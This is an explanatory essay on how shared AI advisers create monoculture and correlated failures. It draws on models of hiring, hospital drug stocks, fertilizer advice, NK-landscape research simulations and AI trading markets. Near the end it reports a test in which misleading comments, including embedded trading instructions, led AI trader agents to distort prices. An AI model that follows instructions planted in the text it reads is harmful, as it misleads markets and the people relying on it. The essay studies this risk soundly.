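An AI may also learn from opinions that it helped to form. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model this with people who each start with an independent estimate of some number, such as how long a factory closure will last. In each round, people average the estimates of those they listen to, and mix in the AI's answer. The AI then updates its answer:

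new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current estimates

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a low ρ means the AI updates quickly. Everyone eventually agrees on one estimate, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure how far it is from the plain average of the original estimates, which is the best estimate possible with the available evidence.

The AI can bring people closer to that average if its designers weight each group's estimates correctly. But the right weights depend on who listens to whom and who uses the AI, which the designers don't know precisely. Some weights improve learning under all plausible conditions if the AI updates slowly enough, but practically none do if it updates too quickly. A fast AI keeps taking in opinions it has just influenced, and so amplifies groups whose views already count for too much.

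Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones, each of which learns from people who know about a particular topic and mainly influences them. The local AIs improve learning in every case the researchers consider, and replacing them with a global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. This is a reason to doubt that drawing on more people is enough to improve a shared adviser, but the model assumes that nobody receives new evidence after the start.

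### The option nobody tries

An adviser could avoid some of these problems by collecting results, such as how often each hospital ran out of the drug. Bad results can break a cascade, but only if someone has tried the practice that produces them. The survey gives an example from Cao, Han and Hirshleifer in which option *a* pays either 1 or −1, option *b* pays either 2 or −2, and everyone sees the payoffs of earlier choices. If the early evidence favors *a* and it pays 1, people may choose it forever and never learn that *b* would have paid 2. They explore too little, where exploring means trying an option that doesn't look best now to learn whether it is better.

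Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use a standard model of this problem called the two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Each of two options succeeds with a fixed probability that nobody knows. Everyone starts with the results of the same few trials of each option. People then choose in turn and are greedy, meaning they always pick the option with the higher success rate so far.

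Suppose that option A works 60 percent of the time and option B 50 percent, but in the first five trials of each, A worked twice and B three times. Everyone then chooses B. As results come in, B's recorded success rate moves toward 50 percent, but A's stays at 40 percent because nobody is trying it. Nobody will find out that A is better unless B has a run of failures bad enough to pull its recorded rate below 40 percent.

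Hedden and Raghavan compare one record that everyone shares with *k* separate records, each visible only to its own group. The shared record represents monoculture, where everyone relies on one decision system, and the separate records represent polyculture, where different groups rely on different systems. At the end, an observer combines all the records and checks which option has the higher success rate. In simulations of 1,000 choices, the observer more often failed to identify the better option with one shared record than with several separate ones, and failures became rarer as the number of separate records grew. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that, over a long enough series of choices, the observer is always more likely to fail with the shared record.

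The proof relies on the fact that greedy choosers eventually settle on one option. Suppose that, given the early trials, a group sharing one record has a 20 percent chance of settling on the worse option. A single shared record then fails 20 percent of the time. If five groups keep separate records, all five settle on the worse option with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,000 times. If at least one group settles on each option, the combined records contain plenty of results for both, and the observer can tell which is better. In general, if each group settles on the worse option with probability *W*, one shared record fails with probability *W* and *k* separate records fail with probability *W*ᵏ.

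The theorem is about what the observer could learn, and the choosers may do no better. Each of the five groups still has a 20 percent chance of settling on the worse option, so in the long run the expected share of people using it is the same under both arrangements. When everyone shares one record, either everyone uses the worse option or no one does, so there is no other group to compare with. With five records, some groups are probably using the better option, but the others benefit only if someone compares the records and tells them.

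### Replies to the exploration argument

Hedden and Raghavan think that critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture, and argue that a single system built from several algorithms could avoid some of these dangers. They call the exploration problem perhaps the most compelling objection, but offer three replies to it.

Real platforms do explore. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn sometimes show users items that their algorithms rate lower, to learn whether the ratings are wrong. Software can do this systematically by giving a bonus to options whose value is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite Li, Raymond and Bergman, who found, using data from a Fortune 500 company, that a hiring algorithm of this kind selected a more demographically diverse group of candidates than greedy algorithms did.

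A search engine can explore with little risk, since a poor result wastes only a few seconds of a user's time and the company sees at once whether anyone clicks on it. A hospital that tries a different stock rule takes a larger risk, and the result may never reach its adviser. The trial would also have to last a long time, because a few hospitals that held 30 days' supply would see only higher costs until the factory closed. Hedden and Raghavan themselves worry that users would reject an adviser that gave some of them worse advice for the benefit of others.

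Their second reply is that varied users explore "for free". If people's preferences differ enough, or some people ignore the recommendations, the shared record will include results for several options. A small number of risk-seeking people can produce enough information for everyone. In the hospital case, an island hospital might keep a large stock whatever the AI advised, and others could learn from it if they allowed for its location. This reply is strongest when few organizations take the AI's advice, which is also when a shared adviser is least likely to cause correlated failure. It is weaker when organizations are cautious, since Hedden and Raghavan note that risk-averse users add no useful exploration. Hospitals and governments are probably more cautious than most users.

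The third reply is that scarcity forces variety in hiring. Two firms can't hire the same person, so even if all firms rank candidates identically, most of them have to try candidates further down the list. Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulating firms that hired from a pool of 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Scarcity forced some exploration, but firms with independent starting information still did better than firms that shared the same limited information.

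Scarcity gives no such protection when organizations choose practices. One hospital's decision to hold 5 days' supply doesn't prevent others from doing the same, and all 100 can adopt the rule on the same day. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their theorem gives "a strong reason to favor polyculture" wherever anyone can choose any option regardless of what others do, and they leave medicine to future work. They suggest that competition may preserve some variety even without scarcity. For example, drug companies that used the same AI would avoid all pursuing the same compound, because only one could patent it. A hospital has no comparable reason to hold a different amount of stock from its neighbors. If it expects to lend its surplus in a shortage, it would pay for the extra stock while the others shared the benefit.

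## How shared advice changes the odds of many failures at once

Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 5 percent chance of running out of an essential drug in any year. On average, five run out each year, whether their failures are independent or all have the same cause. A shared cause changes how often many of them run out together.

If each of 100 hospitals has a 5 percent chance of running out in a given year and the failures are independent, 20 or more run out in the same year about once in 9.5 million years. If all the failures have one common cause, no hospital runs out in 95 percent of years and all 100 do in the other 5 percent.

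Real hospitals probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a factory closure makes every hospital run out, and in all other years each hospital has an independent 4.04 percent chance of running out. Each hospital's total risk is still 5 percent, because 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 = 0.05. Four out of five failures are still local, but a year with 20 or more failures now comes about once a century, roughly 95,000 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

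| Cause of failures | Average number of failures | Chance of 20 or more | Average of the squared number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 1 in 9.5 million | about 30 |
| Mixed | 5 | 1 in 100 | 120 |
| Fully shared | 5 | 1 in 20 | 500 |

Adding more hospitals doesn't dilute the shared part of the risk. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this in their work on AI traders:

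variance of the average = (1 − r) × v / N + r × v

Here N is the number of organizations, v is the variance of one organization's outcome, and r is the average correlation between any two. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. In the mixed case r is about 0.19. With 100 hospitals, the share that runs out typically differs from 5 percent by 9.7 percentage points, and with 10,000 hospitals by 9.5. If failures were independent, the typical difference would be 2.2 points with 100 hospitals and 0.2 with 10,000.

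Correlation can help as well as harm. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that AI traders with accurate information brought the price closer to an asset's true value as their share of the market grew. But when all the traders read the same misleading commentary, a market made up only of AI traders had pricing errors five to seven times the baseline.

### When failing together costs more

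If harm is proportional to the number of failures, all three arrangements in the table cause the same harm on average. When a hospital runs out, its patients are then harmed by the same amount whatever happens elsewhere, so an adviser that lowered the failure rate even slightly would be worth having.

The arrangements differ in expected loss if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If harm grows as the square, as in the last column of the table, ten failures do 100 times as much harm as one. Fully shared advice would have to cut each hospital's risk from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent to match the expected loss of about 30 from independent failures (0.003 × 100² = 30). If partly shared advice halved the hospitals' independent failures to 2.5 percent, a new common cause with a yearly chance of just over 0.2 percent would cancel the benefit.

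Limited rescue capacity can make the difference even larger. Suppose emergency services can resupply only 20 hospitals. The average number of hospitals left without help each year is practically zero if failures are independent, 0.8 in the mixed case and 4 if failures are fully shared, an increase that no realistic improvement in the advice could offset.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. Suppose one hospital's failure to isolate a patient is enough to start an epidemic. If 100 hospitals each had an independent 5 percent risk of that failure per year, an epidemic would start in 99.4 percent of years. If they all followed one isolation rule that failed everywhere or nowhere, with the same 5 percent risk, an epidemic would start in only 5 percent of years.

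The pandemic offers some evidence of the harm to patients when a hospital is strained and its neighbors cannot take them. French, Hulse and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe how shortages of space, staff and supplies led some US hospitals to adopt crisis standards of care, under which staff attend to the immediate needs of larger groups instead of seeking the best outcome for each patient. *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* covers 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 US Veterans Affairs hospitals. Patients treated in intensive care when demand for it was at its peak had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated there when demand was low.

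*Construction of a demand and capacity model for intensive care* estimates how many extra people would die in England if hospitals ran out of beds. In an optimistic scenario for the winter of 2020–21, demand stayed within capacity, so there were no extra deaths. In a pessimistic scenario, there were between 49,178 and 103,735. These scenarios were illustrations, not forecasts, and England as a whole does not appear to have run out of beds.

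These studies make it plausible that harm rises steeply once hospitals are full, but they don't show that it rises as the square. The Veterans Affairs figures also show only a correlation, and patients who arrived at the peak may have differed in other ways. In all three studies, a disease caused the pressure, not a shared practice, so they are evidence only about how harm grows.

In finance, acting together can itself cause harm. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models AI agents that manage people's investments using the same market data and risk models. One agent could sell without much effect, but the market can absorb only so much selling at once, so when all of them sell, they help cause the price fall they are trying to escape. Each agent's risk check then responds to the new prices.

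### Why firms might choose a shared algorithm that leaves them worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that shared advice can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing fails. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

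A small example uses the Mallows model, one of the ways of generating imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan study. In this model, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's staff put the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5 percent of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

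| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore choose it and get 61.7, although both would have got 62.1 by relying on their staff.

The loss arises at the firm that hires second. If it uses the same algorithm as the first firm, it has to take the algorithm's second choice. Its own staff would have assessed the remaining candidates independently and might have found a good one whom the algorithm had ranked last. A more accurate algorithm also helps the first firm take the best candidate, which leaves a weaker pool for the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions corresponding to these effects, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms rationally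 choose the algorithm and end up worse off.

The paradox can be limited to a narrow range of accuracy. In the example, it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Below that range, the algorithm is no longer the better choice whatever the other firm does, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one case with two firms and three candidates, sharing the algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, the average value is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Some other ways of generating rankings produce no loss, and in one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same ranking as its competitor than using an equally accurate independent one. Losses can be larger if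 bad hires cost more than they produce, because the total value can then fall from positive to negative.

### How bad shared rankings can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that if every candidate is worth at least zero, the total value of the hires in any equilibrium is at least half of what the best possible choice of advice would produce. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) An equilibrium here is a situation in which no firm can gain by changing its source of advice while the others keep theirs. The result holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings.

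The proof compares the firms' hires in the equilibrium with their hires under the best choice of advice. If at least half the value of the best hires lies in people who, in the equilibrium, have already gone to firms hiring earlier, then the equilibrium hires include those people and are worth at least half the best total. Otherwise, more than half the value lies in people who are still available when the firm that would hire them under the best choice takes its turn. Each firm could expect to do at least that well by switching to the better source of advice. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half.

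The guarantee requires that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to order them correctly as incorrectly, however it ranks everyone else. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, the guarantee falls from a half to a fifth. If rankings can be wrong in any way, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

Kleinberg and colleagues also give an example that gets arbitrarily close to the limit of one half. The firms in it would do best if they all switched to the same alternative ranking, so the loss comes from a poor choice of shared adviser rather than from sharing itself.

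*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) finds a much larger advantage for independent rankings. It models many firms that fill a fixed number of jobs, and assumes that each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent and very large ones are rare enough, the firms together hire almost exactly the best applicants as the number of firms grows. This is because an applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly, and with enough firms, a better applicant's highest score is nearly always above a worse applicant's. When all firms use one score, adding firms doesn't help, because the error in an applicant's score is the same at every firm.

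This advantage depends on the kind of errors firms make. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough, firms that evaluate applicants independently end up choosing at random, because the highest score mostly reflects the largest error in an applicant's favor.

Applicants may also prefer the shared score. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people are hired either way. With a shared score, anyone who gets one offer gets offers from every firm they applied to and can take their favorite. Peng and Garg find that applicants who get jobs are therefore happier with them on average, although some strong applicants are more likely to end up with no job.

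### One system that pools many

Both hiring models compare many separate judgments with one. A shared system could instead combine the separate judgments. Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulating 1,000 candidates and various numbers of firms. In one arrangement, all the firms shared a single imperfect estimate of each candidate's value. In another, each firm had its own independent estimate, which was equally accurate. In a third, a shared system gave every firm the average of those separate estimates. The shared average led to the best hires. Separate estimates led to slightly worse hires, and the single estimate led to the worst.

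Averaging reduces error because independent errors partly cancel. The errors in the simulation had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the error in the average of 25 estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √25 = 0.1. Separate firms collectively have the same information, but each hiring decision uses only a small part of it.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build a pooled system in many real cases. Its designer would have to collect the information and judgments that each firm now produces for itself, which could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. They expect competition to help, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good candidates whom the shared system overlooks. They also point out that separate evaluators are unlikely to make independent errors, since people share biases and developers train algorithms on overlapping data. Shared errors make separate systems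 less valuable, but they also leave fewer independent errors for a pooled system to cancel.

Pooling also can't supply evidence that nobody has. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how often several models all get the same case wrong. If developers train three models on independent data and each has a 5 percent chance of error on a case, all three fail with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But suppose they train all three on the same 100 records, and the case belongs to a type that makes up 1 percent of the population. There is a 37 percent chance that the records contain no example of that type, and all three models may then make the same mistake.

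Retraining on the same records helps only if the errors come from randomness in the training process. If the records lack the relevant kind of case, the developers need more data. With 500 records, the chance of having no example falls to 0.7 percent. For the hospitals, the missing examples would be long factory closures. Records from calm years don't include any, so pooling those records across more hospitals would not supply them.

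### From hiring to practices

The hiring results depend on scarcity, but stock rules and most other practices aren't scarce. If a shared adviser lowers every hospital's risk and the total harm is just the sum of each hospital's harm, the hospitals are better off, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox can't arise. The guarantee of at least half the best total doesn't apply either, because its proof is about firms taking candidates from one another and adds up the value of hires without counting any extra harm from simultaneous failures. Peng and Garg's advantage for independent judgment also disappears, since no market moves a hospital with a bad stock rule to a better one. Hedden and Raghavan's pooling result applies more easily, because averaging reduces error whether or not anything is scarce.

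Another dilemma appears if harm grows as the square of the number of failures. Suppose shared advice cuts the risk of failure at each of 100 hospitals from 5 to 3 percent but makes them all fail together. A manager who considers only how often their own hospital fails will take the advice. If all 100 managers do so, the expected loss rises from about 30 to 300. This tenfold increase is far larger than the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, but it assumes the extreme case in which all failures coincide.

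Managers might refuse to follow the adviser if their own hospital lost more when others failed at the same time. Suppose each failed hospital's loss is proportional to the number of hospitals that fail together, which gives the same squared total. If the other 99 follow the adviser, a hospital that joins them has an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3. If it stays independent, its expected loss is only about 0.2, because the others can usually help when it fails. On these figures, only five of the 100 hospitals would choose to follow the adviser.

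This gives some support to Hedden and Raghavan's view that organizations seek independent information when they benefit from it. But the managers would have to know how many others were following the same advice, and patients or the government might bear most of the losses.

Banks are a closer comparison than hiring, since many of them can hold the same assets. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes a model by Nicholas Beale, David Rand and Martin Nowak in which making individual banks safer may make the financial system more dangerous. Their paper, *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, explains that a bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money across different assets, but the system may suffer if many banks spread theirs in similar ways.

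Making two banks more alike can make each one safer but a double failure more likely. In an example with two independent assets, each asset has a 9 percent chance per year of losing 60 percent of its value and a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. A bank fails if it loses at least half its money. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10 percent chance of failing, and both fail together 1 percent of the time. If both split their money equally between the assets, each bank's risk falls to 2.8 percent, but they always fail together, so the chance of a double failure rises to 2.8 percent. Holding different assets is better only if a double failure does more than ten times the harm of a single one. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, a double failure does only four times the harm, so splitting the money is better in this example.

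Scarcity does matter for some practices. If an adviser tells every hospital to call the same backup supplier in a shortage, the first few callers get the drug and the rest get nothing. Markets may also react to shared advice. In the freight market studied in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), prices, capacities and ratings respond to the choices of AI agents. The agents agree closely on the first day, but whether they keep agreeing depends on the market's rules and institutions. Higher prices might discourage some hospitals from using an overbooked supplier, but they would do less to discourage a 5-day stock rule, which causes no visible problem until deliveries stop.

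### When the advice is an amount

Advice about an amount, such as a stock level, can be wrong by a little or a lot. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) models this kind of advice for farms, where a recommendation can be too high or too low. Part of the error is specific to each farm, and part is common to every farm that uses the same AI model. Across many farms, the farm-specific errors largely cancel, but the common errors add up.

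Each farm bears a private cost from its own error, and society bears a further cost that grows as the square of the farms' combined error. Unlike hospital failures, these errors can offset each other, because one model's excess can make up for another's shortfall. If all models are equally accurate and their common errors are independent, the expected total loss with many farms is proportional to

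1 + λ × s × H

where λ is the weight on the social cost and s is the common share of each model's error. H measures concentration by adding the squares of the models' shares of farms, so it is 1 if every farm uses one model and 0.5 if two models have half each.

Usually one model is more accurate, and moving farms to another raises their private costs. Belgaid calculates when the move is still worthwhile. With many farms and two models, it pays to move at least a few farms to the less accurate model if

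λ > (extra error of the less accurate model) / (2 × s × error of the more accurate model)

where error means the average squared error. If the second model's error is 20 percent larger and a quarter of each model's error is common, the threshold is 0.2 / (2 × 0.25) = 0.4.

To see how much variety might help, Belgaid used results from AI models that recommend fertilizer for five cereal systems in Morocco. Each farm could be assigned any of the three most accurate models for its crop, as long as the average private error rose by no more than 10 percent. The best mixture cut the modeled loss by 10.89 to 41.53 percent compared with using only the most accurate model, and by 19.41 percent on average. Most farms still used the most accurate model, from 57 percent for maize grown for silage to 92 percent for irrigated wheat. Dividing the farms equally among the three models also reduced the modeled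 loss, but raised private error by 23 to 99 percent.

These gains depend heavily on two assumed values that nobody has measured for these farms. Belgaid set λ at 20 and s at 0.25, which makes the social cost five times the private cost when every farm uses one model. The percentages also don't describe harvests, profits or pollution, because the models' errors are measured against existing fertilizer recommendations, not against what would have grown best.

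The gains depend just as much on whether different models make different mistakes. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the models' common errors, the reduction in loss fell to between 1.19 and 15.94 percent. At 0.95 or above, farms using three different models were practically no safer than farms using one.

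## Simulations of AI advice spreading through a population

The models so far cover one decision at a time, such as which of two stock rules to use. Real organizations make many choices that affect one another, which soon makes the algebra unmanageable. Researchers therefore write the rules into a program, run it many times from different random starting points, and average the results. Like the models above, a simulation shows only what follows from its rules, but researchers can change only one rule and see how the outcome differs.

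### Strategies as strings of choices

Several of these simulations use the NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin introduced in 1987 to study evolution. In the model, an organization's strategy is a string of N yes-or-no choices, and every possible string has a score. The value of each choice depends on K other choices.

To build a landscape, the program picks K other choices that affect each choice. For every combination of values that a choice and its K others can take, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, which is the choice's contribution to the score. A strategy's score is the average of its N contributions. With N = 20 and K = 9, each choice has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible contributions, and there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible strategies.

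Two choices are enough to show why this makes searching hard. Suppose a hospital decides whether to hold a large or a small stock of a drug, and whether to pay for monthly or daily deliveries. The scores are:

| | Monthly deliveries | Daily deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Large stock | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Small stock | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A hospital with a large stock and monthly deliveries scores 0.6. If it only cuts its stock, it runs out between deliveries and falls to 0.2. If it pays for daily deliveries but keeps its large stock, it wastes money and falls to 0.5. Making both changes would raise its score to 0.8, but a hospital that changes one thing at a time, and keeps only changes that help, will stay at 0.6. Its strategy is a local peak, meaning that no single change can improve it.

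When K is 0, there is only one peak, and small improvements always lead to it. When K is at its maximum, N − 1, changing one choice redraws every contribution, so a strategy's score doesn't help predict its neighbors' scores. A strategy is a local peak if it scores higher than all N of its neighbors, which in this case has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 20 choices, there are on average 2²⁰/21, or about 50,000, local peaks, and nearly all of them are lower than the highest one.

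### Fast sharing and slow sharing

Copying lets an organization jump to a distant part of the landscape, but it can also bring everyone to the same local peak. In their working paper *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman (2005) simulated problem solvers who copied more successful ones. On a complex problem, groups improved faster at first but ended up with worse solutions if information could reach everyone in a few steps, or if members looked at one another's solutions more often. Members of these groups soon copied the best strategy anyone had found, which left few people looking elsewhere. When information spread more slowly, members spent longer improving their own strategies, and some of them reached higher peaks.

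Experiments with people have had mixed results on whether well-connected groups do better. *Collaborative learning in networks* reports 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people solved a complex problem. Well-connected groups did better, even though the researchers had chosen a problem that should have favored poorly connected ones. They attribute this partly to the network's influence on how much each person explored, whereas the simulated people in Lazer and Friedman's model follow a fixed rule. In a data science competition described in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, poorly connected groups won every trial.

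A more recent simulation, *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), suggests one reason results might differ. Its simulated people can copy a solution or work together to find one that neither would have found alone. Poorly connected groups did better when most people copied, and well-connected groups did better when most collaborated. An AI that gives every hospital the leading hospital's stock rule would let them copy it as if each were directly connected to the leader. An AI that helped hospitals combine what they know might be closer to collaboration.

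### One hundred research teams and one adviser

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) adds an AI adviser to the NK landscape. An epistemic monoculture is a community whose members all investigate questions in the same way. The simulation has 100 research teams, each facing 20 choices. In the paper's example, the teams are developing a drug, and their choices include a machine-learning method, an animal for testing and a way to involve local people in clinical trials. The AI can advise on ten of the choices but not on the other ten, such as those that depend on how patients behave.

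Every team starts with a random strategy and takes one action per round. In the main results, a team has a 10 percent chance of copying the best of the teams it knows. Otherwise it either asks the AI or tries changing one choice in which it has expertise. The AI advises on ten choices and returns those of whichever team currently scores highest, so every team that asks in the same round gets the same answer. A team adopts a change only if its own score rises. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities without AI.

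The AI's value depended mostly on how separable its ten choices were from the other ten. At K = 9, each choice has ten influences, counting itself. When about eight or more of the ten lay in the choice's own half of the strategy, the AI improved final scores as long as teams used it at low to moderate rates. When seven or fewer did, the AI made almost no difference at best, and heavy use lowered scores.

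The AI also reduced diversity in every setting, by 25 percent on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity by counting the choices on which each pair of teams differed, averaging over all pairs, and adding up the averages across rounds. Nearly every community ended up with all 100 teams using one strategy, with or without an AI, so a lower total means that teams became alike sooner.

The loss of diversity was also a poor indicator of harm. Diversity fell most where the two halves were most separable, but the AI helped most there too, because teams were converging on better choices. Where the halves were closely linked, diversity fell less, but scores stagnated or dropped.

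Fazelpour and colleagues identify two causes of harm, one of which is premature agreement. The AI spreads the best choices found so far, which brings quick gains but can lead the whole community to settle on a local peak before anyone has found a better one. Lazer and Friedman found the same effect in fast networks. Premature agreement explains why heavier use of the AI reduced its benefits even on separable problems.

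The other cause is advice that doesn't fit the recipient's other choices. In the two-choice example, the leading hospital scores 0.8 with a small stock and daily deliveries. If an AI can advise only on stock, it will tell a hospital with monthly deliveries to hold a small stock, which would lower its score from 0.6 to 0.2. In the simulation, the hospital would see this at once and refuse. It would lose only the round it spent asking, but enough lost rounds leave a community with fewer independent discoveries to copy.

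Teams with less expertise gained more from the AI in the long run. The AI brought large early improvements whether each team could explore 5 or 15 of the 20 choices itself. By the end, communities of narrow specialists kept a small benefit, while communities of broadly skilled teams often finished worse off than if they had never had the AI. In Latin America, the countries with the fewest pension experts relied most on Chilean consultants, and under this model they would have had the most reason to do so. Unlike Bolivia's officials, however, the simulated teams could tell immediately whether advice improved their results.

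### Random advice and tailored advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one is to recommend the choices of a team picked at random from the top tenth, instead of always recommending the leader's. This helped when the problem was separable. When its halves were completely separate, the AI stayed beneficial even under heavy use, because teams no longer all received the same set of choices and several different sets could work well. When the halves were closely linked, random advice did about as badly as uniform advice, just as a hospital with monthly deliveries gains nothing from hearing about another hospital's small stock.

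Tailoring the advice to each team was the more successful remedy. The AI considered the team's whole strategy, tested each of the ten changes it could recommend, and suggested the one that would raise that team's score most. This improved results across a wide range of problems, including those where uniform advice did harm. At low rates of use, diversity was about the same as without an AI, or slightly higher, because teams in different positions received different suggestions.

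Tailored advice fits each team better than uniform advice, but it also changes one choice at a time instead of ten. To separate these effects, Fazelpour and colleagues tested a version in which the AI still copies all ten choices from another team, but picks the team whose choices would work best for the team asking. This version also did much better than uniform advice, which is good evidence that better fit caused much of the improvement.

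Tailoring helped less when the two halves were completely separate, and random advice then did slightly better. At K = 9, each of the ten choices in the AI's half of such a problem depends on the other nine, so that half alone has about 2¹⁰/11, or 93, local peaks. An AI that always suggests the best single change will lead each team to the nearest peak. An AI that could suggest two changes at once did better. So did communities whose teams had most of their expertise in the ten choices the AI couldn't advise on, because those teams explored what the AI left out.

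The tailored adviser is highly idealized. It has a full record of every choice a team has made, although much of what real organizations do is unwritten, and it predicts the result of each change perfectly. Fazelpour and colleagues also ran a version that sometimes suggested a random change by mistake, and it did only slightly worse. This result offers limited reassurance, because random mistakes differ from one team to the next and the teams reject the harmful ones immediately. The mistakes that matter for correlated failure are the ones a shared adviser repeats to everyone and nobody notices for years.

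### When half the community has no AI

An earlier simulation by largely the same group gives more reason for caution about both remedies. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025), each of 100 researchers again faces 20 choices, but K is 5 and the AI advises on only four of the 20. In one version, researchers ask the AI when they would otherwise have looked at a colleague's work. The untailored AI already picks at random from the ten best performers, as in the later paper's remedy. Its users do well in the early rounds and then settle on an inferior solution.

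The tailored AI tries all 16 combinations of its four choices and recommends the best one for the person asking. When researchers had a 25 percent chance of consulting this AI, their community did better than any other. At 75 percent, the community also settled on an inferior solution, and the best community was one in which half the researchers had the tailored AI and half had no AI.

In another version, researchers ask the AI instead of exploring for themselves. The untailored AI, which now copies the single best performer, always produced the worst community. The tailored AI generally produced the best, with the mixed community close behind. In the mixed community, good solutions found with the AI spread through ordinary copying to the half that didn't consult it, so a community could get most of the benefit without everyone using the AI. However, the model leaves out competition between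 researchers, and a hospital might not agree to go without an adviser that its rivals use.

### High scores and joint failures

All the NK simulations above measure how well a community performs, usually by its members' average score. None of them includes an event that makes many organizations fail at once. They also cannot represent a hidden weakness, because a strategy's score is fixed and every team learns it immediately and exactly. If the hospitals' 5-day stock rule were a choice on such a landscape, its score would already include the harm from rare factory closures, and a hospital would reject the rule if that harm were too great. Fazelpour and colleagues recognize that their model understates the harm from bad advice, which in reality may appear much later and be difficult to undo.

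These simulations are still somewhat relevant to joint failure, because they track how soon everyone adopts the same strategy. Suppose a community would agree on a strategy after 60 rounds without an AI but after 20 rounds with one. Suppose also that each round has a 1 percent chance of an event that ruins everyone using that strategy. The AI adds 40 rounds in which the event would hit the whole community, and the chance that it happens at least once in those rounds is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. After round 60, the community is equally exposed with or without the AI. On these assumptions, an AI matters more for how early organizations become alike, and for whether the strategy they agree on is fragile, than for whether they become alike at all.

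To study correlated failure properly, researchers would have to give some strategies a weakness that doesn't affect their scores until a particular event occurs, then count how many organizations fail in the same round. They could also compare an AI that recommends the highest-scoring strategy so far with one that looks for strategies that survive the event.

### Traders who read the same news

Simulated markets come closer to this, because they include shocks and use real AI models rather than a rule standing in for one. Ross and colleagues built a market for a single asset whose true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 a third of the way through, and drops to 90 after another third. AI traders see a noisy estimate of this value, while other traders buy and sell at random, and the price moves with the balance of orders. Each run uses one AI model, and the researchers vary its share of the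 market. The AI traders improved prices when they had good information and distorted them when they read the same misleading commentary.

When all the traders were AI agents with good information, the price differed from the true value by an average of about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The best-performing models traded most heavily when the price was wrong. Acting alike helped here because the agents were all correcting the same error.

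In the misinformation runs, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. With neutral comments, every order the agents placed moved the price toward the true value. With the misleading comments, the share of orders that did so in an all-AI market fell to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Claude Haiku and 42 percent, worse than chance, for Claude Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

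This is a clear case of correlated failure, and each additional agent makes the distortion worse. But the test was severe. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily a model follows instructions in the text it reads. None of the comments contradicted the others, and the traders had no other source to check.

Ross and colleagues also examined whether using different models would help. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value, and measured how similar the remainders were for each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs were more alike, and capability explained roughly half of the variation in similarity. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. They estimated that averaging over any number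 of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model.

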